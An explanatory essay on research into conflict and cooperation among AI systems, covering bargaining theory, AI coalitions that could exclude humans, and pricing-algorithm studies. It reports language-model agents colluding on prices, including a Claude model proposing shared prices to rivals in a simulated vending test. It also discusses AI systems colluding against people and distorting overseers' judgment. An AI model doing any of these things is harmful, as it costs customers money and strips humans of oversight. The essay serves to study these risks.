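Powell's model shows how a shift in power can lead to war. Suppose war destroys 20% of the value of what two countries are fighting over, and the rising country's chance of winning will go from 30% this year to 60% next year. If the declining country fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of the total value. If it waits, the rising country can demand what it could then expect from a war, which is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. That leaves the declining country with only 52%, so if it cares enough about the future,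 it attacks now. The rising country would gladly promise to demand less, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. If its chance of winning were going to rise only to 50%, waiting would leave the declining country with 60%, and there would be no war.

Powell found that patient states fight when the shift in power, multiplied by the share of value that survives a war, is greater than the share that war destroys. Rapid shifts are dangerous because slower ones give the two sides time to adjust their deal. Powell wasn't writing about AI, but rapid progress in AI seems a likely source of such shifts.

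Powell also doubted that private information explains as much about war as scholars had thought. Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted. If he is right, helping AI systems share information would prevent some conflicts but not others.

Both explanations assume that the parties are rational and bear the losses from the wars they fight. Clifton warns that AI systems may follow rules of thumb that don't fit these assumptions. He also expects AI to change the problem, because AI systems may have new ways to make commitments, model each other, and modify themselves or create successors.

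### Reasons for concentrating on the worst cases

The Center gave s-risks as its own reason for working on conflict. It didn't explain why this meant preventing failures rather than promoting cooperation more widely, but the connection is easy to infer. Suppose an ordinary future is worth 100, and there is a 1% chance of a catastrophic conflict worth −1,000. One project makes every ordinary future better by 10, which adds 9.9 on average. Another halves the chance of catastrophe, which adds only 5.5, so the first project looks better. But for someone who gives the catastrophe ten times as much weight, the second project adds 50.5.

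Clifton also states that the losses from failed bargaining may "massively increase with the capabilities of the actors involved". This is plausible, but it isn't enough to justify focusing on conflict, because the gains from successful bargaining may increase as well. Higher costs of war also make more deals acceptable. In Fearon's example, raising the cost of war from $20 to $40 lowers the value of fighting to $10, so each side would now accept any share above that. Rational parties should therefore fight less often when war is more destructive, just as players in the game of Chicken should swerve more often when the crash would be worse. The argument for concentrating on conflict is stronger if accidents, haste or unreasonable demands could still cause a war.

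Another reason is that people with very different values can agree that destruction is bad. Two countries can agree that losing 3 each in a war is a waste, even if they agree on nothing else. The preface comes close to making this point, since the Center expected the agenda's questions to matter on a range of moral views. The further claim that such agreement makes avoiding conflict a better target than improving cooperation is an inference. Improving cooperation often raises the question of how to share the gains, and people may disagree about what is fair.

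This common ground doesn't cover everything the Center cares about, though. The same reader who questioned the definition of s-risks imagined an AI developer who wanted factory farming "to make it to the stars". Such a developer might willingly help prevent wars between AI systems, but would not count the animals' suffering as a loss.

### Whether other safety work matters more

Shah wrote that the agenda's focus on conflict makes sense if s-risks far outweigh the risk of human extinction. If s-risks are worse than extinction but not overwhelmingly so, he expected other technical safety research to do more good. An AI system that doesn't care about people seemed to him a more likely danger, and one that technical work could address more directly.

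Another commenter objected that many plans for safe AI keep a person in charge of the system, so the conditions under which people come to believe an AI system's commitments matter on almost any moral view. Shah still wouldn't have recommended working on those parts of the agenda. But he amended his opinion so that it no longer sounded as if the agenda were useful only for s-risks, and added that it might be quite important for strategy research. Flo, who summarised the agenda for Shah's newsletter, was more enthusiastic and thought work on cooperation would be useful in many scenarios and under most value systems.

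In the same discussion, a reader asked whether a focus on s-risks led to different technical goals. Clifton answered that it definitely changed which parts of AI safety he would study first. He said it could also draw attention to dangers in alignment work itself, such as "near misses", where an attempt to give an AI system human values goes slightly wrong with terrible results. But for the agenda, he had tried to choose directions that were both especially important for reducing s-risks and valuable to people with other priorities.

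Clifton and Shah could both be right, because research can be useful on many moral views but the best use of a researcher's time on only one. Someone deciding what to work on needs to know whether the research is the best use of their time, as Shah asks, and Clifton's answer doesn't settle that.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) later gave its donors another argument for the wider value of its work. If people should act on a compromise between the values of many agents across the universe, as one theory of cooperation implies, then even well-aligned AI systems need to cooperate with agents whose values differ from theirs. This premise is much more contentious than the claim that wars are wasteful.

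### Whether aligned AI systems would avoid conflict anyway

In 2022 Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni compared conflict research with alignment more systematically. They assumed that wars between highly capable AI systems could destroy enough value to be worth worrying about, and asked when technical work on conflict would add anything to work on alignment.

Such work can make a difference, they argued, only if advanced AI systems would sometimes get into costly conflicts when nobody intervenes. This could happen even though a very capable system should see that war is wasteful. A spiteful system might not regard harm to others as a waste. Systems that do want peace might become able to start a catastrophic war before they can make binding promises or prove what they know. Adopting the technology needed for such promises and proofs might also be risky for them in the early stages of a race.

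The other requirement is that research on conflict adds something to research on alignment. It would be redundant if aligning AI systems with their overseers were both enough to prevent unwanted conflicts and the only way to do so. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni doubted that alignment was enough and that it was the only way.

An aligned system should normally check with its overseer before doing anything irreversible. For it to start a war that its overseer wouldn't endorse on reflection, it must either lack some skill needed to avoid the conflict or misunderstand what its overseer wants, and checking with the overseer must fail to prevent the mistake. Checking could fail if an earlier catastrophe had left the overseer unable to answer, or if the system had already distorted the overseer's judgment. Developers might also have settled on a design that can't make the necessary commitments.

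It is harder to see how anyone could influence an AI system whose alignment has failed. The three authors suggested intervening early, with crude changes to training. Suppose a developer trains two systems together and keeps whichever scores higher. Each system then benefits when the other does badly, and may learn to pursue that as a goal in itself. A developer who stops making them compete removes that pressure, even without knowing what other goals they are learning. They compared this with human evolution, where an observer might not have predicted what people would value, but could have predicted that they would sometimes want to help or harm each other.

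If this works, a misaligned system might still do terrible damage, but it would be less likely to create suffering on purpose. That would matter most to someone who thinks some futures are worse than extinction. The argument depends on the system keeping the attitudes it learned early in training, which was hoped for but had not been shown.

They also considered whether to leave the work until aligned AI assistants could do it much faster. They agreed this was a good reason to postpone some questions, but not questions about irreversible decisions that people or AI systems might make before then. They thought alignment research might still be the better way to reduce conflict, and argued only that conflict research deserved some share of the effort.

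In a footnote, they said that improving cooperation between AI systems could have downsides, such as helping the systems "to collude at the expense of humans". They left these downsides out of their analysis but said that an overall assessment should include them. This is a large omission, because successful collusion, as in a cartel, isn't a conflict. So the conditions they set out can show that research would reduce conflict, but not that it would do good overall.

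### Why developers may not solve the problem by default

If the AI systems can't be relied on to avoid conflict themselves, perhaps their developers can arrange for them to avoid it. Stefan Torges examined this possibility in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021). He started with the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the American and Soviet governments came close to total nuclear war even though both thought it would be a moral catastrophe. Torges argued that making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would not have guaranteed a peaceful outcome.

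His main reason is that there may be several reasonable agreements and no neutral way to choose between them. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together. Stravinsky is worth 4 to one and 1 to the other, Bach is worth 2 to each, and going alone is worth nothing. Stravinsky gives the higher total, while Bach gives the more equal result. If one friend firmly follows a rule of maximising the total and the other a rule of favouring equality, they end up at different concerts. Being more intelligent wouldn't help them, because neither rule is mistaken.

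Differing beliefs can also lead to conflict. One system may think its threat is credible while the other, starting from different assumptions, thinks it is a bluff. They could try to agree on a common rule or set of assumptions, but each choice would favour one of them, so they would face the same bargaining problem.

Torges thought that such mismatches were more likely when developers train their systems separately. As an analogy, he used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Average offers were usually 42–48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Some studies also found that players cooperated less with people from other cultures than with people from their own. Torges regarded this last finding as weak evidence, since distrust of strangers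 could explain it equally well.

He thought that developers' ignorance gave them an advantage over their future systems. They can't yet tell which rule would favour them, but they can see that a catastrophic conflict would be bad for everyone, which should make it easier to agree. They could give their systems compatible ways of bargaining or build a single system together.

It is less clear whether developers would make their systems compatible. If one developer is well ahead and has made its choice, the others do best by adapting to it. In a close race, each may have to choose before seeing what the others have done. If developers release new versions repeatedly, each has a reason to hold out for the arrangement that suits it. All this assumes that developers know about the problem. If they don't, compatibility depends on trial and error or on their systems happening to be similar.

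Torges thought a joint system would be better for the world because no separate systems would be left to fight each other. But he expected merging two organisations to be more troublesome than agreeing on standards, and he knew of no organisations that had merged their work purely to solve a coordination problem. He suggested telling developers about the danger and holding tournaments between their systems before release. He left open how much coordination competition law would allow. An agreement between the leading AI companies might prevent a war between their systems, but it could also be the kind of deal that competition law is meant to prevent.

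### The Center's work in 2025 and 2026

Conflict still mattered to the Center on Long-Term Risk five years after the agenda, but it was no longer the only danger the Center concentrated on. Its *2025 Plans* described conflict as a long-standing focus because it was a major risk factor for s-risks. Taylor's earlier plan for experiments, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, was mainly about AI systems that deliberately create suffering during a conflict. The Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* widened this to suffering that AI systems might create for other reasons, and put more weight on traits such as spite, sadism and a desire to punish.

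This shift supports the reading that the organisation sought to avoid conflict as a way to prevent suffering. Studying sadism outside conflict follows naturally from that aim, but an organisation that mainly wanted AI systems to cooperate would have had little reason to do it.

The new research also provides some evidence that bad character traits can appear unexpectedly. In experiments listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, training language models to write insecure code made some of them give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Across several models, researchers saw misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. According to the center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers were also testing whether training AI systems on games where one side's gain is the other's loss makes them spiteful. This would directly test the worry from 2022 about competitive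 training, but they had not yet published the results.

Clifton stepped down as the Center's executive director in January 2025. DiGiovanni now leads the Center's main work on conflict, which is about *safe Pareto improvements*. These are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In April 2026 the Center published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which still aims to prevent "catastrophic cooperation failures" and gives simulated conflict as a leading example.

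DiGiovanni agrees that advanced AI systems will probably use such methods without anybody's help, but he worries that early systems, or the people in charge of them, might first make commitments that rule these methods out. He also thinks the methods could encourage both sides to demand more. In the example of the disputed territory, a simulated war is worth 4 to the weaker country and a real one is worth 1, so that country has less to fear from a breakdown in talks if the war would be simulated. Each side will therefore want assurance that the other won't raise its demands because a simulation is available.

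Few people are working on these questions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* said that "very limited capacity" was holding back its research on safe Pareto improvements. The center was running a four-week online course that August to find more people to do this research.

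## The worry that cooperating AI systems could leave humanity out

The Center on Long-Term Risk worried mainly about AI systems failing to cooperate, while other writers of the same period asked what would happen if they succeeded. Systems that bargain well with each other, keep their agreements and never fight could still be a disaster for people left out of those agreements.

### Merging instead of trading

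Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, compared AI systems with companies in *trade or merge?* (2008). Two companies that want to work together can trade or merge. Trading means haggling, enforcing contracts, and missing some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder for the owners to ensure that everyone in the larger company works in their interest. Dai suggested that merging might suit AI systems much better, because two systems could create a third to act for both.

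He returned to the idea eleven years later, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), and explained merging in terms of *utility functions*. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. Two AI systems might merge by taking a weighted average of their functions and having a single agent maximize that average.

A merger is attractive because it leaves nobody to break the agreement. In the discussion under the post, Dai imagined two countries, A and B, that roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting a war that A would win 90% of the time. As with a simulated war, the loser may not accept the result. If A would attack anyway after losing the roll, B's overall chance of defeat rises from 90% to 99%.

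One commenter raised the concern that a merged agent may completely ignore the goal that is harder to achieve. For example, one AI system might want forests and another coral reefs, where a given amount of resources produces either three units of forest or one of reef. If the merged agent gives both goals equal weight, it spends everything on forests. If reefs get more than three quarters of the weight, it spends everything on reefs. The problem is milder if each extra unit of forest matters less than the one before, but the two systems must still bargain over the weights.

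One of Dai's two conclusions was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mostly need a country that respects their property. Hanson thought people could do well if the robots kept the peace with humans under the same laws they used among themselves. Dai answered that AI systems able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so working to preserve today's legal institutions would probably be futile.

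He also concluded that safety methods have to preserve an AI system's ability to coordinate with other AI systems, or the system will lose out to those that can. For example, a system that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't. Together these conclusions are uncomfortable, because the ability that might let AI systems do without human laws is one that safe systems may need in order to compete.

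A commenter pointed out that European powers fought each other constantly, yet divided up Africa and much of Asia with little fighting among themselves. A Native American who expected to benefit from whatever laws kept the peace between Europeans would have been disastrously wrong. On this view, AI systems could shut people out without merging or even being at peace with each other. The examples are selective, however. Siam stayed independent partly because Britain and France each preferred its independence to the other's control.

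Other readers doubted that AI systems would find coordination so easy. They suggested that a system's goals might be spread through its neural network in a form that is hard to isolate, and that a program that can copy itself anywhere might break agreements and escape punishment. Dai replied that developers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution did, that some of these should be much better than people at coordinating, and that competition would favour them. One reader accepted that AI systems would improve but expected them to do so gradually, as human societies have, which would give people more time to notice and respond.

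Current AI systems can't merge in Dai's sense. But developers can run many copies of one model and give them all the same extra training, which has no human equivalent.

### People in a machine economy

Critch and Krueger sorted problems into four types, named first for the number of human stakeholders and then for the number of AI systems: single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi. In single/single delegation, one person or well-organised institution gives a task to one AI system. Most earlier technical work on AI safety dealt with this case, but Critch and Krueger expected it not to last, because outsiders would want a share of control over any powerful system, its owners could sell copies, and rivals could imitate it.

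Learning to make one AI system obey one owner could do harm if companies release many such systems before anyone understands how they interact. Critch and Krueger gave the example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms used by competing owners caused a dramatic fall in the stock market. They also gave a good example for the optimists, which was that governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They didn't try to settle which example was the better guide, and argued for preparing either way.

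Critch and Krueger then described how people could lose control without a war. Idealistic founders might set up fully automated corporations to make finance or manufacturing more efficient, and similar corporations might go into mining, oil and forestry. If these businesses could together sustain and expand an economy without people, they would need nothing from humanity, which would then have no influence over them. Critch and Krueger expected the pollution or resource use of such an economy to endanger human life by default, since people can survive in only a small share of the possible future states of the Earth. This could happen without anyone planning it, and no particular person or group would be responsible for preventing it.

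They also worried that a war between AI systems might leave the planet uninhabitable, and that an unexpected coalition of AI systems might take power away from people. Research on coordination could lower the risk of war but raise the risk of such a coalition. They thought that methods that allow a human to be one of the coordinating agents might be "considerably safer in the long run" than methods that exclude people, but added that the methods of the time were poorly suited to including people.

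Cooperating machines could leave people out partly because people are slow and may make worse decisions. People also can't show others what is in their minds, which can shut them out even when they mean well. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player submits a computer program, and the programs can read each other's code. One simple program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. With the payoffs in Clifton's agenda, two players who submit this program get −1 each, and neither can gain by switching to another. A person playing against this program has no code for it to read, so the program defects, and the person can do no better than −2.

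Critch had shown in 2019 that programs can cooperate by proving things about each other's behaviour, as well as by the cruder test of checking for an exact copy. Critch and Krueger feared a "highly-collaborative machine economy" that excludes people because their trustworthiness is so hard to prove mathematically. They proposed searching for "human-compatible equilibria", in which nobody has much reason to replace a person with an AI system. As a first step, researchers could write programs that predict a person's choices well enough to stand in for that person when an AI system decides whether to cooperate. They warned that even this research might backfire by helping AI systems deal very stably with each other and badly with people.

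### Critch's ratings

On 19 November 2020, less than a month before the release of *Open Problems*, Critch rated ten existing fields of AI research. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, defined existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least as serious, morally, as human extinction. He called his scores "entirely subjective", and they allow for harmful uses of the research as well as good ones. Here are two of the scores he gave each field, with the simplest situation to which he thought the field applied:

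| Field | People | AI systems | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | None | One | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and decisions) | None | One | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | None | Several | 2/10 | 6/10 |
| Learning people's preferences | One | One | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Minimising side effects | One | One | 4/10 | 4/10 |
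| Human-robot interaction | One | One | 6/10 | 7/10 |
| Interpretability (understanding how AI systems work) | One | One | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Fairness | Several | One | 6/10 | 5/10 |
| Computational social choice (methods for group decisions) | Several | One | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| Accountability | Several | Several | 8/10 | 3/10 |

Helpfulness scores average 2 for the fields involving no people, 4.75 for those involving one person and 7 for those involving several. Ten subjective scores are weak evidence about the fields themselves, but they fit the worry in *ARCHES* that research may leave people out.

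Multi-agent reinforcement learning got a low score because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. He thought the most helpful projects were probably those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in a competitive setting, since fewer destructive conflicts between fleets would mean less collateral damage to people. But even these projects could help machines to "cooperate and/or collude at the exclusion of humans". People might gradually lose influence, and machines that cooperate better and faster might replace them entirely. He still thought the field was worth studying, because researchers in it see directly how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well.

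Critch was much less enthusiastic about multi-agent reinforcement learning than Dafoe and his co-authors, who favoured it in *Nature* the next year as a way to build cooperative AI. Critch preferred research that prepares for demands society will make of AI developers, such as fairness and accountability. A company can more easily dismiss a proposed rule as impossible if researchers haven't yet shown how to follow it.

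### The debate under the ratings

Much of the criticism was about another of Critch's claims, that work on aligning AI systems with their users is generally unhelpful to existential safety. He thought this work would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave less time to agree on treaties.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that methods for aligning an AI system with one person should also work for a company or a government. He suggested that AI systems representing individuals could then deal with each other through markets and democracies. He agreed that many important problems would remain, but asked which of them technical research could solve. He would have ranked the fields differently, and was struck by the large gap between computational social choice and other fields, including multi-agent reinforcement learning.

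AI systems that represent people well are a good answer to the worry about exclusion, because the people they represent aren't really outsiders. This answer works less well if some people have much weaker representatives than others. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued that even if personal AI systems were powerful and widespread, companies and governments could use their capital to gain more and more power until the rest of the population no longer mattered.

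Critch later replied that giving everyone more power to get what they want doesn't automatically make society better able to survive. He argued that AI systems would also have to fit into society by being transparent and visibly fair and beneficial. He attributed the largest share of existential risk to problems other than AI systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

Rohin Shah disagreed with the ranking of the risks and was much more optimistic that governance would cope by default. His newsletter summary still repeated the warning about cooperative agents and linked to the Cooperative AI workshop.

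Sammy Martin, who was studying learning agents and voting rules, questioned how sharply Critch's ratings separated the fields. Research on which voting rules lead learning agents to cooperate belongs to both multi-agent reinforcement learning and computational social choice, which Critch had scored 2 and 7 respectively. Martin also thought that if AI systems could coordinate in a damaging way, experiments might reveal this early enough for regulators to prevent it.

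In a brief aside, Kosoy made what may be the most important point: if the alignment of individual systems is flawed, it might be better for them to be bad at coordinating. If better coordination did 10 units of good when AI systems were aligned and 90 units of harm when they weren't, it would do good on average only if the chance of successful alignment were above 90%. These figures are invented, and the harm would be smaller if badly coordinated systems were likely to fight wars that killed people anyway. But the example shows why researchers who agree about the effects of cooperative skill may still disagree about whether to work on it.

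### Whether AI systems would collude

All this assumes that AI systems would manage to act together against people's interests. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that this was hard to prevent. One section of his *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that people can readily avoid collusion among superintelligent "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Drexler also thought researchers relied too much on picturing advanced AI as a single rational mind with goals of its own, and proposed thinking of it as a collection of services.

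He later adapted that section for *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which is about the conditions that would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish AI system. Broadly, he thinks collusion is fragile and that developers can naturally create conditions in which it fails without making the systems less intelligent.

For example, several AI systems might check a piece of software for a hidden flaw that would benefit AI systems at people's expense, where a single report is enough to expose it. If each has a 90% chance of staying silent and they decide independently, the chance that all stay silent is about 35% for ten systems and 0.5% for fifty. But if they are copies that always decide alike, that chance is 90% however many there are. Whether this safeguard could work therefore depends largely on whether the systems are independent, and systems that had merged in the way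 Dai imagined would not be.

One reader who found Drexler's argument convincing still thought it depended on careful design and large groups. This reader expected two very capable systems to collude if their exchange was unrestricted. Setting conditions is also easier for oracles, which answer people's questions, than for automated corporations that already trade with each other.

### Humanity as the excluded party

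*Open Problems* gives examples of cooperation that excludes people, firms or states, but none that excludes humanity as a whole. Its definition of cooperation allows for that case, since people could be outsiders to a group of AI systems just as customers are outsiders to a cartel. Dafoe had presumably seen the argument in *ARCHES*, because Critch and Krueger thanked him for editorial feedback on that paper.

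*Open Problems* separates cooperative AI from alignment, which may partly explain the difference. AI systems that pursue goals their owners don't share are an alignment problem, and Dafoe and colleagues placed alignment largely outside their field. But in the machine economy, each automated corporation could be doing what its founders asked, and together they could still exclude everyone else.

This case also weakens the argument that widely shared cooperative skill protects outsiders by letting them join the bargaining. The village downstream could pay its neighbours not to build a dam because it had something they wanted. People in a machine economy might have nothing to offer, or might be unable to convince AI systems that they would keep a deal. The argument holds only if the skills are widely shared among people as well as AI systems, and people have something to bargain with.

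## When cooperation harms those outside the group

People may one day be left out of an economy that machines run, but deals can already harm customers, taxpayers and rival firms who have no part in them, and these losses are easier to measure. Dafoe and colleagues collected cases of this kind in section 5.1 of *Open Problems*.

Dafoe and colleagues use crime as one example of cooperation that harms outsiders. Someone who buys drugs on an anonymous website can't sue a seller who takes the money and sends nothing. Customer reviews reduce this problem for criminals much as they do for shoppers on eBay, and cryptocurrencies give buyers a way to pay. The paper also recommends research on reputation systems, because a good name gives people a reason to keep their promises. These systems work just as well for criminal promises, such as a promise to deliver stolen credit cards.

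People also cooperate in *rent seeking*, which means working to get a larger share of existing wealth instead of producing more. Taxi owners might lobby together for a limit on new licences, and bidders in an auction can form a ring to keep their bids low. A country that becomes more united can also become more dangerous to its rivals. In the earlier example of two sides disputing $100, where war costs each side $20, suppose better organisation raises one country's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. It can now refuse any settlement below $40, up from $30, so its rival is in a weaker position even if they never go to war.

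Societies forbid some kinds of cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues mention students who share answers in an exam, peer reviewers who ask authors to pay for a good review, firms that coordinate their prices, and policymakers who ask for personal payments. In each case, someone relies on the parties *not* cooperating. An employer, for example, can learn something from exam marks only if the students earned them separately.

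### Exclusion and collusion

*Exclusion* is harm that a cooperating group does to those outside it. *Collusion* is cooperation that does harm by undermining competition or a check that others rely on. The two overlap, since a cartel undermines competition and also harms outsiders. Dafoe and colleagues discuss bidding rings together with exclusion, although a ring works by ending the competition between bidders.

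The distinction between exclusion and collusion matters because enlarging the group can have opposite effects. When two villages plan a dam, including the village downstream in the talks gives it some protection, whereas adding another seller to a cartel makes the cartel stronger. Dafoe and colleagues hoped that better cooperative skills would lead to larger and more inclusive cooperation. That would address exclusion, but it would help against collusion only if the newcomers were the people the group was harming.

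### What a cartel costs

Suppose buyers want 10 − P units of a product at price P, and each unit costs 2 to make. If sellers compete hard, the price falls to 2 and they sell 8 units. Buyers would have paid from just over 2 to almost 10 for these units, so they gain 4 per unit on average, or 32 in total. Economists call this gain *consumer surplus*.

A cartel that charges a price P earns P − 2 on each of the 10 − P units it sells. Its profit, (P − 2)(10 − P), is highest when P is 6, where it sells 4 units and earns 16. The remaining buyers gain 2 per unit on average, or 8 in total.

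| | Competition | Cartel | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Units sold | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Sellers' profit | 0 | 16 | +16 |
| Buyers' surplus | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Total | 32 | 24 | −8 |

Of the 24 that buyers lose, 16 goes to the sellers. The other 8 goes to no one, because the cartel doesn't make four units that buyers valued at between 2 and 6 and that would have cost 2 each to make. The sellers have cooperated successfully by the definition in *Open Problems*, since their joint welfare rose by 16. But the deal fails even the Kaldor-Hicks standard when buyers are included, because the sellers couldn't compensate them for a loss of 24 out of a gain of 16.

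The figures are invented, but raising a price that already covers the cost of making one more unit normally costs buyers more than sellers gain, because some worthwhile sales no longer happen. The main exceptions are markets where competition does damage, as when crews competing for the same lake overfish it, or where firms need the extra profit to pay for research.

Cartels are hard to hold together. Two sellers who share the profit equally earn 8 each per round. If one slightly undercuts the agreed price of 6, that seller gets all the customers and earns nearly 16, but if the other then never cooperates again, both earn nothing from the next round on. If δ is how much a seller values profit in the next round compared with profit now, keeping to the agreement is worth 8 + 8δ + 8δ² + … = 8/(1 − δ), which is more than 16 when δ is above one half. With n sellers, δ has to be above 1 − 1/n,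 which is two thirds for three sellers and three quarters for four. Cartel members therefore need patience, memory and believable punishments, which also help people cooperate in useful ways.

### Pricing algorithms that learned to punish

Dafoe and colleagues warned that AI might make collusion more likely even if firms never communicate. Their main experimental evidence came from a new study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two simulated firms competed for hundreds of thousands of rounds, with an algorithm setting each firm's price.

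The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered the two prices from the round before, which makes 225 possible situations. It kept a table of 3,375 numbers, one for each price in each situation, estimating how much profit that choice would bring in the long run. After every round it updated one number:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

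Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ was 0.95. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then gradually shifted to whichever price had the highest estimate. Nobody told them to collude, and they couldn't send each other messages.

Calvano and colleagues measured the algorithms' profits on a scale where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is monopoly profit. The algorithms reached between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings.

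High prices don't prove collusion, because badly trained algorithms might simply be failing to compete. To test for collusion, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, this punishment made the original price cut unprofitable. Collusion also mostly disappeared when the algorithms had no memory or gave little weight to future profit, as one would expect if punishment was keeping prices high.

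These results are convincing evidence of what the algorithms had learned, but the learning took a very long time. At a middle setting, training took 850,000 rounds on average, which is over 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day and about 20 months for one that changes them every minute. Prices started to rise much earlier. Still, in 2020 this was evidence that firms could end up colluding without meaning to, not that they were doing so.

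### Fuel stations and online shops

Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. According to Hammond, a study by Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 9% in markets with any competition, and by 28% in markets with two competitors. If a station makes 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase is a little over 2 cents. That is a small part of the pump price, but it adds up because drivers buy a lot of petrol.

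Hammond regards these results as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude. The larger effect in two-firm markets fits that interpretation, since collusion is easier with fewer sellers. But software could also raise margins by better predicting when drivers will pay more. Calvano and colleagues could rule out such explanations by forcing a price cut and observing the response, which is much harder to do with real petrol stations.

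Hammond also mentions a documented case on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands, where sellers compete for the most prominent offer on a product's page. Other data show that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has risen more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups have grown faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. The faster markup growth, too, could come from collusion, better forecasting, or both.

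### Pricing agents built on language models

The objection that collusion takes too long to learn largely does not apply to language models. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used nearly the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues but had GPT-4 set the prices. Each agent was told in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw past prices and their own sales, and wrote notes to themselves for the next round. Within 300 rounds, they reached prices well above the competitive level.

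Small changes in the agents' instructions had a large effect on their prices. Agents told not to do anything to "undermine profitability" earned close to the monopoly profit. Those told that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more charged less, though still more than competitive firms would. Missing information didn't explain the difference, because agents with the profit wording consistently answered yes when Fish and colleagues asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more.

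The agents' notes help to explain the high prices. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. An agent's notes may not reflect what drives its choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether they do. They rewound the games, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, and let it choose again, and it set substantially higher prices. They also tried to weaken collusion by telling agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, which should work if the agents follow the formula for δ. The average price fell only slightly, from 1.689 to 1.685.

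In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the wording that had led to the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. On Calvano's scale, the average profits work out as follows:

| Pricing agents | Sellers | Share of the possible extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 85% |
| Q-learning | 3 | 64% |
| Q-learning | 4 | 56% |
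| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | 2 | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, told not to undermine profit | 2 | 43% |

GPT-5.2 thus colluded less profitably than GPT-4 had with the same instructions, but two years of progress hadn't made the problem go away.

Fish and colleagues also had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid for an item that was worth the same to both, where the higher bidder won and paid their own bid. Competition should leave the bidders with almost no profit. Agents whose instructions stressed that lower bids mean higher profits earned 11.5% of the item's value each on average, while agents whose instructions stressed that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%. This resembles the bidding rings in *Open Problems*, except that the agents had no agreement. Unlike cartel pricing, the low bids only move money from the seller to the bidders, because one of the two bidders gets the item anyway.

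Agents can also collude by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents acting for firms chose how much to make of each of several products. They split the products among themselves, so each firm faced less competition in its share of the market.

The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments could communicate only through prices. When agents can talk, they may collude by explicitly agreeing on prices. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business. The model proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked".

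More competition can reduce collusion between agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that language-model sellers have more trouble keeping prices up as their number grows from three to five, as the 1 − 1/n formula would suggest. Some of these sellers still wrote plans to watch every competitor's prices and avoid "a race to the bottom".

### What the law can reach

Competition law mostly targets agreements between rivals. Calvano and colleagues pointed out that algorithms that learn to keep prices high without communicating would fall outside it, because there is no agreement to find. A seller may not know what the software is doing. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it wouldn't. A cautious seller could reasonably have believed that answer, but an agent built on a similar model kept prices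 high.

Lawmakers and enforcers have so far focused mainly on software that competing firms share. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and in November 2025 it proposed a settlement that restricts how the software uses competitors' private data. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others into adopting the prices that such an algorithm recommends. Neither the settlement nor the law clearly covers two sellers who separately tell their own agents to maximise profit.

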